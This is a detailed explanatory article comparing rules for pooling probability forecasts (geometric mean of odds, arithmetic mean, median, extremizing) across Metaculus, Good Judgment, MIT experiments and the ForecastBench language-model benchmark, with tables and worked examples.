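These results change how the 2021 test should be read. Recency weighting helps if it is gradual or responds to news, and its benefit late in a question's life may not apply early on. In both studies, changing the weights could affect the score more than changing the rule. In the table above, the median's scores under the best and worst weightings differ by 0.014, while the median and the arithmetic mean never differ by more than 0.004 under the same weighting.

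In both studies, the median was better than the unweighted arithmetic mean by 0.004, even though one study scored only final forecasts and the other scored forecasts at three points in time. The two sets of questions may overlap, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

Hassoun and colleagues also calculated the percentage by which each method scored better or worse than the unweighted median on each question, then averaged these percentages. By this measure, the arithmetic mean's Brier score was 66% worse than the median's, while the average scores in the table differ by only about 3%.

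The reason is that the fraction can be very large when the median is nearly certain and right. Suppose the median is 2%, the arithmetic mean is 5%, and the event does not happen. Their Brier scores are 0.0004 and 0.0025. The difference is tiny, but the second score is more than six times the first. The 66% figure therefore mainly reflects the arithmetic mean's failure to get close to 0% or 100% when most of the crowd is there. This failure may matter more to people who act on small probabilities than they would expect from the 3% figure.

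### Why the geometric mean of probabilities came first

In the 2021 test, the best simple rule was the unscaled geometric mean of probabilities, which gives inconsistent answers for an event and its opposite. It scored 0.114, against 0.116 for the geometric mean of odds. It also produces lower forecasts than the geometric mean of odds, and this happened to offset the Metaculus forecasters' tendency at the time to give "yes" outcomes too much probability.

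The forecaster who ran the test suggested that the crowd erred because many Metaculus questions have the form "Will X happen?", where X is interesting and widely discussed but rarely happens. The volunteers in the ACES study made a similar mistake. MetaculR, an R package for analysing Metaculus data, gives a baseline of 36% for yes/no questions, based on about 900 of them. In the sample that Hassoun and colleagues used, the average forecast was about 44%. The two sets of questions differ, so the eight-point gap is only a rough indication, but it is in the expected direction.

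If two people give forecasts of 20% and 60% for "Will X happen?", the geometric mean of odds is 38.0% and the geometric mean of probabilities is 34.6%. If "yes" answers are rarer than the crowd thinks, the lower number will usually score better. But if the question were "Will X fail to happen?", the same two people would say 80% and 40%, and the geometric mean of probabilities would be 56.6%. That implies a 43.4% chance of X, which is higher than the geometric mean of odds and makes the crowd's overestimate worse.

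A researcher who had recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default rule tested the rules on about 860 Metaculus questions with "yes" and "no" swapped. The swap made no difference to the other rules' scores but considerably worsened those of the geometric mean of probabilities. The researcher had at first suggested using the geometric mean of probabilities to correct for crowds with a known bias towards "yes", but withdrew the suggestion after a later rerun in which it no longer beat the geometric mean of odds.

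A crowd that overestimates the probability of "yes" needs a correction sized from its track record, like the shift τ in the ACES study. The geometric mean of probabilities instead applies a correction that depends on how much forecasters disagree, which isn't necessarily related to how biased they are.

### The gap on later questions

The forecaster who wrote the script later reran it on 856 questions and, separately, on the most recent 330. The new comparison also included two rules based on the beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0% and 100%. The script fitted this curve to the forecasts on each question and used its median or mean as the pooled forecast. All scores below use recency weights.

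| Rule | Brier score, all 856 | Log score, all 856 | Brier score, latest 330 | Log score, latest 330 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.090 | 0.290 |
| Median of fitted beta curve | 0.118 | 0.378 | 0.091 | 0.297 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.091 | 0.294 |
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.391 | 0.094 | 0.310 |
| Mean of fitted beta curve | 0.123 | 0.396 | 0.095 | 0.314 |

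The geometric mean of odds still scored best on the latest 330 questions, but the median was only 0.001 behind on the Brier score and 0.004 behind on the log score. The arithmetic mean was 0.004 behind on the Brier score and 0.020 behind on the log score.

The 330 questions are part of the 856, so subtracting them gives approximate scores for the older 526. On those, the geometric mean of odds scored about 0.132, and both the median and the arithmetic mean scored about 0.140. On the newer 330, the median almost matched the geometric mean of odds, whose lead over the arithmetic mean shrank from about 0.007 to 0.004. Rounding makes these differences uncertain by about 0.001 or more.

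Metaculus forecasts had also become better calibrated. By the site's own measure, the crowd was 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% from 2020 until the test. The geometric mean of odds benefits when a crowd is underconfident, so better calibration may explain part of the change in its lead.

Every rule scored much better on the newer questions than on the older ones. The Brier score of the geometric mean of odds fell from about 0.132 to 0.090, a change several times larger than any difference between rules. Better forecasters and easier questions may each account for some of the improvement. Rules should therefore be compared on the same questions, not by scores from different periods or sites.

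### How much the test can show

The 2021 results did not include margins of error, but a simplified example gives a rough one. Suppose that on every question the arithmetic mean is 30% and the geometric mean of odds is 27%. The geometric mean's Brier score is then better by 0.017 when the event does not happen and worse by 0.043 when it does. If events happen 20% of the time, its score is better by an average of 0.005 per question, close to its lead in the actual test. The standard error of that average over 847 questions is about 0.0008.

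The real margin of error is certainly wider, because the gap between the rules varies from question to question and some questions depend on the same events, which leaves fewer than 847 independent tests. But even if the standard error were three times as large, the lead of 0.006 over the arithmetic mean would be more than twice that error, so it is unlikely to be chance. On the latest 330 questions, the same calculation gives a standard error between 0.0013 and 0.004, so the lead of 0.004 over the arithmetic mean is suggestive at best, and the lead of 0.001 over the median is indistinguishable from zero.

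Another limitation is that the script used final forecasts. People usually want a forecast well before the outcome is known, and the rule that works best when a question closes may not be the best one when it opens. This may matter less than it seems, because Metaculus used to advise authors to close a question between half and two-thirds of the way from its opening to its expected resolution. Many of the final forecasts were therefore probably made well before the outcome.

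However, the test provides almost no evidence about long-range questions. According to *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, only eight questions had a forecast from five years before resolution that could be scored.

The script could not record any forecast below 1% or above 99% because of a limit on the site at the time. A comment on *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* explains that Metaculus accepted forecasts only up to 99%, in steps of 1%. The limit meant the script did not have to handle forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%, but it also narrowed the difference between the rules at the extremes, where they disagree most.

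If half of a crowd thinks an event has a 10% chance and the other half thinks 0.1%, the geometric mean of odds gives 1.0% and the arithmetic mean of probabilities gives 5.1%, nearly five times as high. If a 1% lower limit forces the second group to enter 1% instead, the results are 3.2% and 5.5%, less than twice as high. Metaculus has since lowered its limit to 0.1%, so newer questions could provide a better test of the two rules.

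Even between 1% and 99%, the rules often give almost the same answer. In the sample that Hassoun and colleagues used, the standard deviation of the forecasts on a question averaged about 18 percentage points. If a crowd with that spread is split evenly between 26% and 62%, the arithmetic mean is 44% and the geometric mean of odds is 43%. But if it is split evenly between 7% and 43%, the arithmetic mean is 25% and the geometric mean of odds is 19%.

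Which rule scores better depends on the questions where forecasters disagree widely, and averaging over all questions dilutes their effect. When the 2021 results appeared, a reader suggested repeating the test on only those questions. No one seems to have published such a test, although it would show more about the rules than adding several hundred ordinary questions.

### The bet on the next 100 questions

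A fair test of a pooling rule should use questions that had not resolved when the rule was proposed. The Metaculus question *Will mean log-odds outperform mean probability for the next 100 questions?* set up such a test for the two means. Thirteen people made forecasts, and the Community Prediction was 64%, with a range from 60% to 72%. As of December 2024, the question was closed to new forecasts but had not resolved. No result appears to have been published since.

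The rough margin of error above implies a standard error of between 0.0024 and 0.007 over 100 questions. If the geometric mean of odds is better by 0.004, as on the latest 330 questions, it would win a contest of 100 questions between 70% and 95% of the time. The forecasters were slightly less confident that it would win. A loss would be only weak evidence against the geometric mean of odds, and a win would add little to the evidence from the 847 questions already scored.

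There also seems to be no published comparison of the two means on Metaculus questions that resolved in 2025 or 2026. Some newer work, including the 2026 paper on agentic forecasting, compares ways of pooling forecasts from AI systems instead. MetaculR can compute the median, the arithmetic mean and the mean of log odds from Metaculus data, so a rerun would not require new methods. It would require the time of each forecast as well as its value, because the scores in both studies depended heavily on how the pool treated old forecasts.

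## Do the results hold for other crowds, including language models?

Averaging log odds also does better than averaging probabilities for other crowds that usually lean towards the right answer, but it does worse on questions that many people get wrong. One comparison found each result in seven sets of forecasts. Studies of smaller groups found differences too small to rank the rules with any confidence. A 2024 benchmark pooled language models' forecasts using three rules, and none of the pooled forecasts reached its top ten.

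### Seven wins and seven losses

Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, scored several pooling rules on 14 sets of human forecasts. Four come from the Good Judgment Project, one for each of its four years. Three come from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC), a later IARPA programme with questions on geopolitics, economics and the environment. Two of the HFC crowds were paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the third joined by invitation or recommendation. The other seven come from experiments at MIT, in which groups of 20 to 51 people answered yes/no questions on topics such as state capitals and the prices of artworks. The MIT researchers wanted questions that the majority was likely to get wrong.

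For each question, Wang and colleagues computed the arithmetic mean of everyone's final probabilities. They also averaged the log odds of those forecasts and doubled the average, a rule they call Logit. This is the geometric mean of odds, extremized by a fixed factor. The doubling turns a pooled 60% into 69% and a pooled 70% into 84%. They did not report the geometric mean of odds without the doubling.

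The table gives Brier scores on the 0–1 scale, so they are half the published values. "Majority right" is the share of questions on which most people leaned towards the correct answer.

| Dataset | Questions | Majority right | Brier, arithmetic mean | Brier, Logit | Log score, arithmetic mean | Log score, Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment, year 1 | 94 | 90% | 0.103 | 0.058 | 0.365 | 0.185 |
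| Good Judgment, year 2 | 111 | 92% | 0.087 | 0.040 | 0.323 | 0.138 |
| Good Judgment, year 3 | 122 | 95% | 0.057 | 0.033 | 0.242 | 0.131 |
| Good Judgment, year 4 | 94 | 96% | 0.076 | 0.033 | 0.296 | 0.119 |
| HFC 1 (paid workers) | 72 | 88% | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.373 | 0.205 |
| HFC 2 (paid workers) | 80 | 86% | 0.092 | 0.087 | 0.313 | 0.267 |
| HFC 3 (invited) | 86 | 92% | 0.072 | 0.061 | 0.268 | 0.257 |
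| MIT 1a | 50 | 58% | 0.226 | 0.341 | 0.633 | 1.338 |
| MIT 1b | 50 | 76% | 0.174 | 0.217 | 0.520 | 0.782 |
| MIT 1c | 50 | 74% | 0.174 | 0.179 | 0.521 | 0.524 |
| MIT 2 | 80 | 61% | 0.240 | 0.250 | 0.672 | 0.718 |
| MIT 3 | 80 | 68% | 0.221 | 0.281 | 0.634 | 1.047 |
| MIT 4a | 90 | 62% | 0.237 | 0.332 | 0.686 | 1.380 |
| MIT 4b | 90 | 72% | 0.167 | 0.243 | 0.497 | 1.003 |

Logit won on every tournament set and lost on every MIT set, by both scores. The median always fell between the two.

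The log scores can be converted back into the probability each rule in effect gave to what happened. Over the four Good Judgment years, this was 74% for the arithmetic mean and 87% for Logit. Over the seven MIT sets, it was 55% for the arithmetic mean and 38% for Logit. Always answering 50% would have earned a better log score than Logit on six of the seven MIT sets. The arithmetic mean scored better than always answering 50% on all seven, though only just on MIT 4a.

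Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the quality of the crowds. Logit pushes the pooled forecast further in the direction the crowd already leans. This helps when the crowd leans the right way nine times in ten, as in the tournaments, but hurts when it does so only six or seven times in ten and the pooled forecast is already extreme enough.

The format of the MIT answers makes the push larger. In four of the seven sets people answered only yes or no, which has to be treated as 100% or 0%. The arithmetic mean is then the share of people who said yes, but the mean of the log odds depends on what the analyst substitutes for 0% and 100%. Suppose 60% say yes and 40% say no. If the analyst substitutes 1% and 99%, the plain geometric mean of odds is 71%, and doubling the log odds makes it 86%. With 0.1% and 99.9%, the same vote gives 80% and 94%.

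Moving the pooled forecast from 60% to 86% improves the expected Brier score only if a 60–40 majority is right more than 73% of the time. Across the MIT sets, majorities of all sizes were right between 58% and 76% of the time, and narrow majorities are presumably right less often than wide ones.

The forecasts in those four sets were therefore spread as widely as forecasts can be, which left plenty of room for the rules to differ. But the spread came from the answer format, because somebody who says "yes" to a trivia question may be only 60% sure. The other three MIT sets recorded how confident people were, and the arithmetic mean still did better on them, although its Brier score margin was 0.010 or less on MIT 1c and MIT 2.

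The tournament results don't show how much of Logit's gain came from the averaging scale. If everyone in a crowd says 74%, both means are 74%, but doubling the log odds gives 89%. That gain is as large as the one on the Good Judgment sets, and none of it comes from the averaging scale. Forecasts in the Good Judgment crowd did differ widely, so the scale probably contributed something there. For the HFC crowds, we can't tell from the scores alone how far apart the forecasters were.

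### More than two outcomes, and fewer people

The tournaments also asked questions with more than two possible outcomes, and Wang and colleagues scored six sets of them. By the log score, Logit beat the arithmetic mean on five. It did worse on HFC 3, the invited crowd, scoring 0.893 against the arithmetic mean's 0.839. This doesn't quite fit the explanation above, because the most popular answer was right on 68% of the HFC 3 questions, against 57% and 61% for the two crowds of paid workers, where Logit narrowly won. But HFC 3 was the smallest of the six crowds, with 87 people and about 26 answers per question, so the loss could be partly chance.

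Wang and colleagues mainly studied another way to improve a pool, choosing whom to include. With no track record to go by, they rated each forecaster by how well the person's answers across many questions matched other people's. The five formulas they used either reward agreement beyond chance or estimate the person's score from others' answers. They then pooled only the top-rated tenth of the crowd, or the top ten people if that was more.

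Selecting the better forecasters mattered more than the choice of rule. With everyone included, the average Brier score over all 14 sets was 0.145 for the arithmetic mean and 0.159 for Logit. With only the selected people, the arithmetic mean scored between 0.111 and 0.115, depending on the formula used to rate them. Logit scored between 0.122 and 0.133 on the same people, which was worse, but not significantly. Wang and colleagues suspect that once the better forecasters are selected, extremizing mostly adds variance.

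On the Good Judgment sets, selecting people and pooling with Logit each helped by roughly the same amount. With one of the rating formulas, the arithmetic mean of the selected people's forecasts had an average score of 0.041, the same as Logit for the whole crowd. Doing both lowered the score to 0.034.

The method needs people who answer many questions, because a rating based on a few answers is mostly noise. The gains on the HFC sets were small, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the smaller number of forecasts per person. The method does not help with a single question put to experts who have never forecast together.

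### The plain average of log odds

*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) tested the unextremized geometric mean of odds, which Wang and colleagues left out. It compared this rule, calculated as the simple average of log odds, with 20 other ways of pooling, including the arithmetic mean and the median. Most of the rest were weighted averages that favoured people who gave narrow ranges, wrote longer comments or showed some other sign of care.

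Their three datasets differ a good deal. For the first, repliCATS, 25 researchers and students met for two days in the Netherlands in 2019 and estimated whether published findings in social and behavioural science would hold up when other scientists repeated the study. The answers were already known from earlier replication projects. The second comes from a University of Melbourne team in the IARPA tournament. The third is a sample from the Good Judgment Project. For each question, Hanea and colleagues drew ten people's final forecasts at random, did this ten times, and averaged the results.

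| Dataset | Questions | Forecasts per question | Came true | Brier scores across the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repliCATS | 25 | 25 | 52% | 0.11 to 0.15 |
| Melbourne team | 155 | 6 to 48 | 19% | 0.09 to 0.10 |
| Good Judgment sample | 304 | 10 | 26% | 0.06 to 0.08 |

The differences between rules are small, and Hanea and colleagues say that none of them are significant. (They print the two-sided Brier formula but describe the scores as running from 0 to 1. The Good Judgment range fits the 0–1 scale, since the arithmetic mean averaged 0.08 on that scale in the other study.)

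They report the ranking of the rules with some confidence. The arithmetic mean was among the worst rules on at least two of four measures in every dataset. The measures were the Brier score, calibration, how far the pooled forecasts were from 50%, and how well the rule separated events that happened from events that did not. The median was among the worst on at least one measure in every dataset, though it did slightly better than the arithmetic mean on the Good Judgment sample.

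The plain average of log odds was neither notably good nor notably bad. On the replication questions it was among the best on calibration, which Hanea and colleagues consider the least stable of the four measures, but mediocre on the other three. On the Good Judgment sample it gave the most extreme forecasts of any rule they tried there.

The most consistent winner was an extremized arithmetic mean. Hanea and colleagues averaged the probabilities and then pushed the result away from 50% with an S-shaped curve. On the replication questions, the curve turns 60% into 77% and 70% into 94%. They chose the curve's shape to perform best on the same questions they scored, an advantage the plain average of log odds did not have. With only 25 replication questions, that advantage could be large.

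On all three datasets, the arithmetic mean was on the correct side of 50% more than 84% of the time. They expect extremizing to work when that share is high and to do badly when it is low, and the results on the MIT datasets support this.

The Good Judgment forecasts were spread widely enough, at least some of the time, for the pooling rules to give different results, because the average of log odds gave the most extreme forecasts and the arithmetic mean some of the least extreme. The forecasts in the other two datasets seem less likely to have been spread widely enough. In both, people gave a private estimate, saw the estimates and reasons of the rest of their group, discussed them, and then estimated again in private. Hanea and colleagues pooled the second estimates, and the discussion probably brought many of them closer together.

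The replication's 25 questions are also too few to detect a real advantage of ordinary size. If two rules typically differ by three percentage points, the standard error of the difference in their Brier scores over that many questions is about 0.006, the same as the geometric mean's lead over the arithmetic mean in the Metaculus test with recency weighting.

### Groups of four

The question of how discussion affects a pool is much older. In *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*, Seaver (1978) had ten groups of four people, mostly graduate students, use five procedures. In one, the members did not interact, and in another, they talked until they reached a consensus. The other three were the Delphi method (people revise their answers after seeing feedback from the others, without meeting), the Nominal Group Technique (a structured meeting) and a mixture of the two. Under each procedure,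 the groups gave probabilities for 20 questions with two possible answers, 100 in all, and drew probability curves for another 20 questions whose answer was a percentage.

Seaver pooled the answers to the two-choice questions with the arithmetic mean, a weighted geometric mean, and the pari-mutuel model, which treats the group like bettors at a racetrack and takes the odds at which their bets balance. When a question has two answers, the rescaled geometric mean of probabilities is the same as the geometric mean of odds, so his study compared the two main rules more than 40 years before the Metaculus test.

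He did not name a best formula in his summary. His main finding was that an equal-weight average of the answers people gave separately generally scored as well as anything the groups produced after interacting. Interaction made the probabilities more extreme but less well calibrated, and the type of interaction had little effect.

The two rules could differ only a little in an experiment like this. Suppose four people assign one of the two answers probabilities of 55%, 60%, 75% and 90%. The arithmetic mean is 70% and the geometric mean of odds gives 73%. The geometric mean does better if such answers are right more than about 71% of the time, and worse otherwise.

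Seaver also found that the pooled probabilities were quite well calibrated before any interaction, and clearly better calibrated than the individuals' probabilities. The Good Judgment crowd's arithmetic mean, by contrast, lay too close to 50%, so the geometric mean probably lacked one of its usual advantages in Seaver's study. A group of four also cannot show what happens in a crowd of several hundred, which is almost certain to include a few very low or very high forecasts.

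### Pools of language-model forecasts

A user can cheaply put the same question to several language models, or to one model several times, and pool the answers. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests such pools only on questions whose answers nobody knew when the models gave their forecasts. Some of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The rest are about how published statistics will change, such as whether the number of protests in a country will rise by a given date.

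Karger and colleagues ran three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) with three different prompts written by superforecasters, which gave nine forecasts per question. They pooled the nine by the median, by the geometric mean and by what they call the geometric mean of log odds, presumably the geometric mean of odds. They did not include the arithmetic mean, so the ForecastBench results can't be used to determine which of the two main rules works better for language models.

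None of the three pools made the top ten on either of the paper's leaderboards. The tenth-place Brier score was 0.137 on the 200 questions that people also answered and 0.143 on the full set of 1,000, so the pools scored no better than that. On the 200 questions, the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096, the general public's median forecast 0.121, and the best single model 0.122.

Part of the gap exists because most of the top entries had seen the human crowd's forecast for the market questions, which helps considerably. The best entry without that forecast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prompt telling it to reason step by step, scored 0.136. So one of the three models in the pool, used alone with a different prompt, did at least as well as nine forecasts combined.

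Karger and colleagues had expected pooling to help because, on Metaculus, the whole crowd did better than small groups of its best forecasters. That result may not hold for nine forecasts from three models. Metaculus pools forecasts from dozens or hundreds of people who have read different things. Models that share much of their training data are likely to share mistakes, and averaging does not cancel a shared mistake. Wang and colleagues also warn against using their method on machine forecasters trained in similar ways on similar data.

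The pooling rules also give similar results when the forecasts are similar. If three models give 20%, 25% and 30%, the arithmetic mean is 25.0% and the geometric mean of odds is 24.8%. But if two models give 2% and 40%, the arithmetic mean is 21% and the geometric mean of odds is 10.4%. Karger and colleagues do not report how often the nine forecasts were that far apart.

The rules probably diverge most on the benchmark's combination questions, which make up half of the 1,000. Each pairs two events and asks for the probability of all four possibilities: both happen, only the first, only the second, or neither. Some of these probabilities will be small, and the models handled the combinations badly. Also, if the geometric mean of odds is taken one possibility at a time, the four results may not add up to 100%. Suppose one model gives the four possibilities 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and another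 gives them 10%, 70%, 10% and 10%. The arithmetic means are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, which add up to 100%. The geometric means of odds are 34%, 34%, 10% and 10%, which add up to only 87%. Anyone pooling this way has to rescale the results or pool all four possibilities together.

The models in these pools date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Stronger models might agree more closely, which would make the choice of rule matter less, or they might give more confident forecasts near 0% and 100%, which would make it matter more. It is likewise unclear how much the choice matters when pooling repeated runs of a single system.

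ForecastBench could be used to test the rules directly, because Karger and colleagues publish the individual forecasts of the models, the superforecasters and the general public, along with the outcomes as they become known. The public's forecasts may be the most useful for comparing the rules, because at least 40 people answered each question and most had little or no forecasting experience. On the Good Judgment data, the arithmetic mean fell furthest behind with untrained volunteers working alone.

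## Is the geometric mean more accurate, or only more extreme?

Most of the geometric mean's lead on Metaculus disappears once each mean is given its best extremizing factor. The remaining lead is visible in the log score but barely in the Brier score. In the ACES study, a larger advantage remained after a similar correction. The geometric mean therefore seems to have a small advantage beyond being more extreme.

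Alex Mennen, who defends the arithmetic mean in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, raised the objection behind this comparison when discussing the Metaculus results. He argued that averaging log odds always gives a more extreme pooled forecast than averaging probabilities. The crowds in the tests were underconfident, so almost any rule that moved their pooled forecasts away from 50% would have scored better. Mennen did not expect the geometric mean to win if both means used their best extremizing factors. He also did not expect the plain geometric mean to beat an arithmetic mean extremized just enough to be equally extreme on average.

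The geometric mean of odds is not always more extreme than the arithmetic mean of probabilities, because it can be less extreme when forecasts lie on both sides of 50%. If five people say 30% and one says 99%, the arithmetic mean is 41.5% and the geometric mean is 51.5%, which is much closer to 50%. Such cases are probably uncommon, so the geometric mean is still more extreme on average, and the objection still applies.

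Extremizing the arithmetic mean also can't always reproduce the geometric mean. Suppose two forecasters give one event probabilities of 1% and 50%, and two others give another event 25% and 26%. The arithmetic mean is 25.5% for both events, so any extremizing factor will give both the same probability. The geometric mean of odds gives 9% for the first event and 25.5% for the second. If events like the first really happen less often than events like the second, the geometric mean uses information that the arithmetic mean loses. If they happen equally often, the geometric mean's only possible advantage is that it is more extreme.

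### Why a pool may need extremizing

Mennen gives a case in which both means are wrong by the same amount. Two forecasters start at 50%, each finds a separate piece of evidence against the event, and each moves to 25%. Both means are 25%. But each piece of evidence cuts the odds to a third, so the two together cut them to a ninth, a probability of 10%.

The combined forecast depends on where the forecasters started as well as on their evidence. If both started at 10% and moved up to 25%, each found evidence that triples the odds. Together, the two pieces of evidence raise the odds from 1/9 to 1, or 50%. If both had started at 50% and moved down to 25%, the same calculation would give 10%. Someone who sees only the two forecasts can't tell which answer is right.

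For any number of forecasters n with separate evidence and a shared starting point (the prior), the correct answer is

pooled log odds = prior log odds + n × (mean log odds − prior log odds)

With a prior of 50%, the prior log odds are zero and the formula is the geometric mean of odds extremized by a factor of n. This supports averaging log odds, because the formula depends on the forecasts only through their mean log odds. But it supports an extremized average, and the factor of n is right only if no two forecasters share any evidence.

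A reader's counterexample shows that this factor can fail badly. Two people each draw a large sample of balls from the same urn and find that about a quarter are black. Whatever they believed beforehand, both now say there is a 25% chance that the next ball is black, and the right pooled answer is 25%. As Mennen replied, their evidence isn't independent in the required sense, because each could expect the other to find roughly the same proportion.

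Extremizing can also help when one forecaster knows more than another. Suppose one forecaster says either 99% or 1% and is perfectly calibrated, while another knows nothing and always says 50% about events that happen half the time, and so is also well calibrated. When the first says 99%, the arithmetic mean is 74.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 91%, but the event happens 99% of the time. Correcting the geometric mean takes an extremizing factor of 2, and correcting the arithmetic mean takes a factor of about 4.3. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* states the general result that averages of well-calibrated probabilities are underconfident.

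### Random error and missing information

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) distinguished two causes of underconfidence in the Good Judgment crowd. The first affects the arithmetic mean but probably not the geometric mean, while the second affects both means and the median.

The first cause is random error on a scale that stops at 0% and 100%. If the best possible forecast is 90%, a forecaster can err upwards by at most 10 points but downwards by as much as 90. Suppose two forecasters misjudge the log odds by 2 in opposite directions, so that one says 98.5% and the other says 55%. The arithmetic mean is 77%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 90%, the best possible forecast. The more extreme answer is also more accurate here, but the example assumes that errors are symmetrical in log odds. Baron and colleagues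 make the same assumption for convenience and don't claim to have shown it.

The second cause is that sensible forecasters allow for what they don't know. Someone whose own evidence points to 80% may say 67%, because there is probably other evidence that would change their estimate. But the group holds much of the evidence that each member is missing, so its forecast should be more confident than its typical member's. If everyone says 60% for different reasons, a person who knew all the reasons could be much more confident than 60%. Baron and colleagues model this caution by multiplying each forecaster's log odds by a constant c below 1. Multiplying by 1/c undoes it. Moving from 80% to 67% halves the log odds, so in that case the correction is to multiply by 2.

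Baron and colleagues simulated both causes together. They took 100 "best possible" forecasts between 50% and 99.5%, added random error to the log odds, shrank the results towards 50%, and looked for the factor that best recovered the original forecasts from the mean and from the median. Applying a single factor brought the arithmetic mean within half a percentage point of the original. This supports Mennen, because it means an extremized arithmetic mean can correct for random error almost as well as averaging log odds. However, the simulated forecasters disagreed by the same amount on every question. On real questions, some crowds agree closely and others are deeply split, so one factor can't suit them all, whereas the geometric mean moves further from the arithmetic mean when forecasters disagree more.

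They then looked for the best factor on 80 yes/no questions from the first year of the Good Judgment Project. On each question, they split forecasters into experts and non-experts by self-rated knowledge.

| Forecasters | Pool | Brier score, not extremized | Best factor | Brier score at best factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Arithmetic mean | 0.187 | 2.43 | 0.148 |
| Experts | Median | 0.176 | 1.78 | 0.160 |
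| Non-experts | Arithmetic mean | 0.196 | 3.08 | 0.139 |
| Non-experts | Median | 0.184 | 2.34 | 0.153 |

Without extremizing, the median beat the arithmetic mean in both groups, but with the best extremizing factor for each, the arithmetic mean beat the median in both by about as much. Comparing plain averages can therefore give the opposite result from comparing extremized ones, as Mennen worried.

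The table has no row for the geometric mean of odds. Baron and colleagues say only that averaging log odds seemed to do slightly better than extremizing the average probability, and that this might depend on how precise forecasters are when they give extreme forecasts.

The best factor was smaller for the median than for the mean, as expected if random error affects only the mean. It was also smaller for experts than for non-experts, presumably because experts felt they were missing less information. The factors are less certain than the reported standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.09 suggest. These measure how much each factor changed when Baron and colleagues left out one question at a time. Leaving out one question in 80 barely changes the data, so the standard error from this test (a jackknife) is about nine times as large, or about 0.5 for the experts' factor of 2.43 and 0.8 for the non-experts'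 3.08. Baron and colleagues also dropped one question that seemed misleading, on which the mean forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. Dropping such a question raises the best factor.

### How much evidence forecasters share

If extremizing corrects for evidence that is spread across a group, the right amount depends on how much of that evidence the members share. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate this with a coin drawn at random from a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. If two forecasters each see one flip of the coin land heads, each should say there is a 2/3 chance that it is two-headed, whether they saw the same flip or different ones. The pooled forecast should be 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different flips.

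Their full model treats everything anyone could know about an event as a large collection of small pieces of evidence, some for the event and some against. The event happens if the evidence for it outweighs the evidence against it. Each forecaster sees the balance of some of the pieces and gives the correct probability based on that. The model uses probits, which behave much like log odds, and gives a formula for how far to extremize the average when all forecasters see the same amount of evidence and every pair shares the same proportion of it.

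For ten forecasters who each see 5% of the evidence, the formula gives these factors:

| Share of one forecaster's evidence that another also has | Extremizing factor |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13.8 |
| 10% | 6.0 |
| 50% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 1.1 |
| 100% | 1.0 |

A little overlap in forecasters' information removes most of the need to extremize. Ten people who read the same newspapers are probably closer to the bottom of this table than to the top. The model also implies that when forecasters know different amounts, moving the pooled forecast slightly away from 50% is more likely to help than to hurt on any one question.

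This fits several results from the Good Judgment Project. Satopää and colleagues note that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needed little or no extremizing. Each member knew a lot and shared it with the others, so pooling their forecasts added hardly any evidence.

On 44 superforecasters' forecasts of 123 events, the model had a Brier score of 0.123, compared with 0.128 for the plain geometric mean of odds and 0.132 for the arithmetic mean of probabilities. For each event separately, the model estimated from the forecasts alone, without using any outcomes, how much evidence the forecasters shared.

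Satopää and colleagues also split these scores into parts, including calibration and resolution, which measures how well the pooled forecasts separate events that happened from events that didn't. Extremizing moves forecasts without changing their order, so it can improve calibration but has almost no effect on resolution. The geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean by 0.001 on calibration and 0.003 on resolution. If that pattern is real, most of the geometric mean's advantage here came from ranking the events better, not from being more extreme. But only 23 of the 123 events happened, and a difference of 0.003 could easily be chance.

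### Away from 50%, or away from the base rate?

Extremizing usually means moving a forecast away from 50%. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) argue that it should mean moving away from the base rate, which is how often such events happen. It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, Arizona, so a 40% forecast of rain there is bolder than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%.

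They attribute the need to extremize to double counting. Every forecaster starts from the base rate and adjusts it for their own evidence. An average of their forecasts counts the base rate once per forecaster instead of once in total, so it stays too close to the base rate. Mennen's example of a 10% prior illustrates the same problem. The right pooled forecast there moves up from 25% to 50%, while extremizing away from 50% would move it below 25%.

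Shared evidence weakens the case for extremizing and can reverse it. In one example, two experts estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Both start by thinking that every default rate is equally likely, and each looks at two past borrowers. The first sees two defaults and estimates 75%. The second sees one default and one repayment, and estimates 50%. The arithmetic mean is 62.5%.

If the two forecasters looked at four different borrowers, then three of the four defaulted, and the correct pooled forecast is 67%. If one borrower appeared in both samples and defaulted, then only two of three borrowers defaulted, and the correct pooled forecast is 60%. In the second case the arithmetic mean is too extreme, and the geometric mean of odds, at 63.4%, is slightly worse.

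Lichtendahl and colleagues call the move back towards the base rate anti-extremizing. They tested their method on forecasts of loan defaults and defective used cars, made by machine-learning models trained on the same data. According to the published version, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, the method anti-extremized between 18% and 73% of the time, depending on the dataset. It did so more often when the individual forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate. Extremizing therefore does not necessarily help when the pooled forecasts come from similar models.

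### Both means at their best factor

The researcher who had recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default tested Mennen's prediction on resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus. The researcher extremized both means by factors from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.05 and kept the best factor for each. At those factors, the two means had identical Brier scores, but the geometric mean of odds had the better log score. It also needed a smaller factor, as expected, because it was more extreme to begin with.

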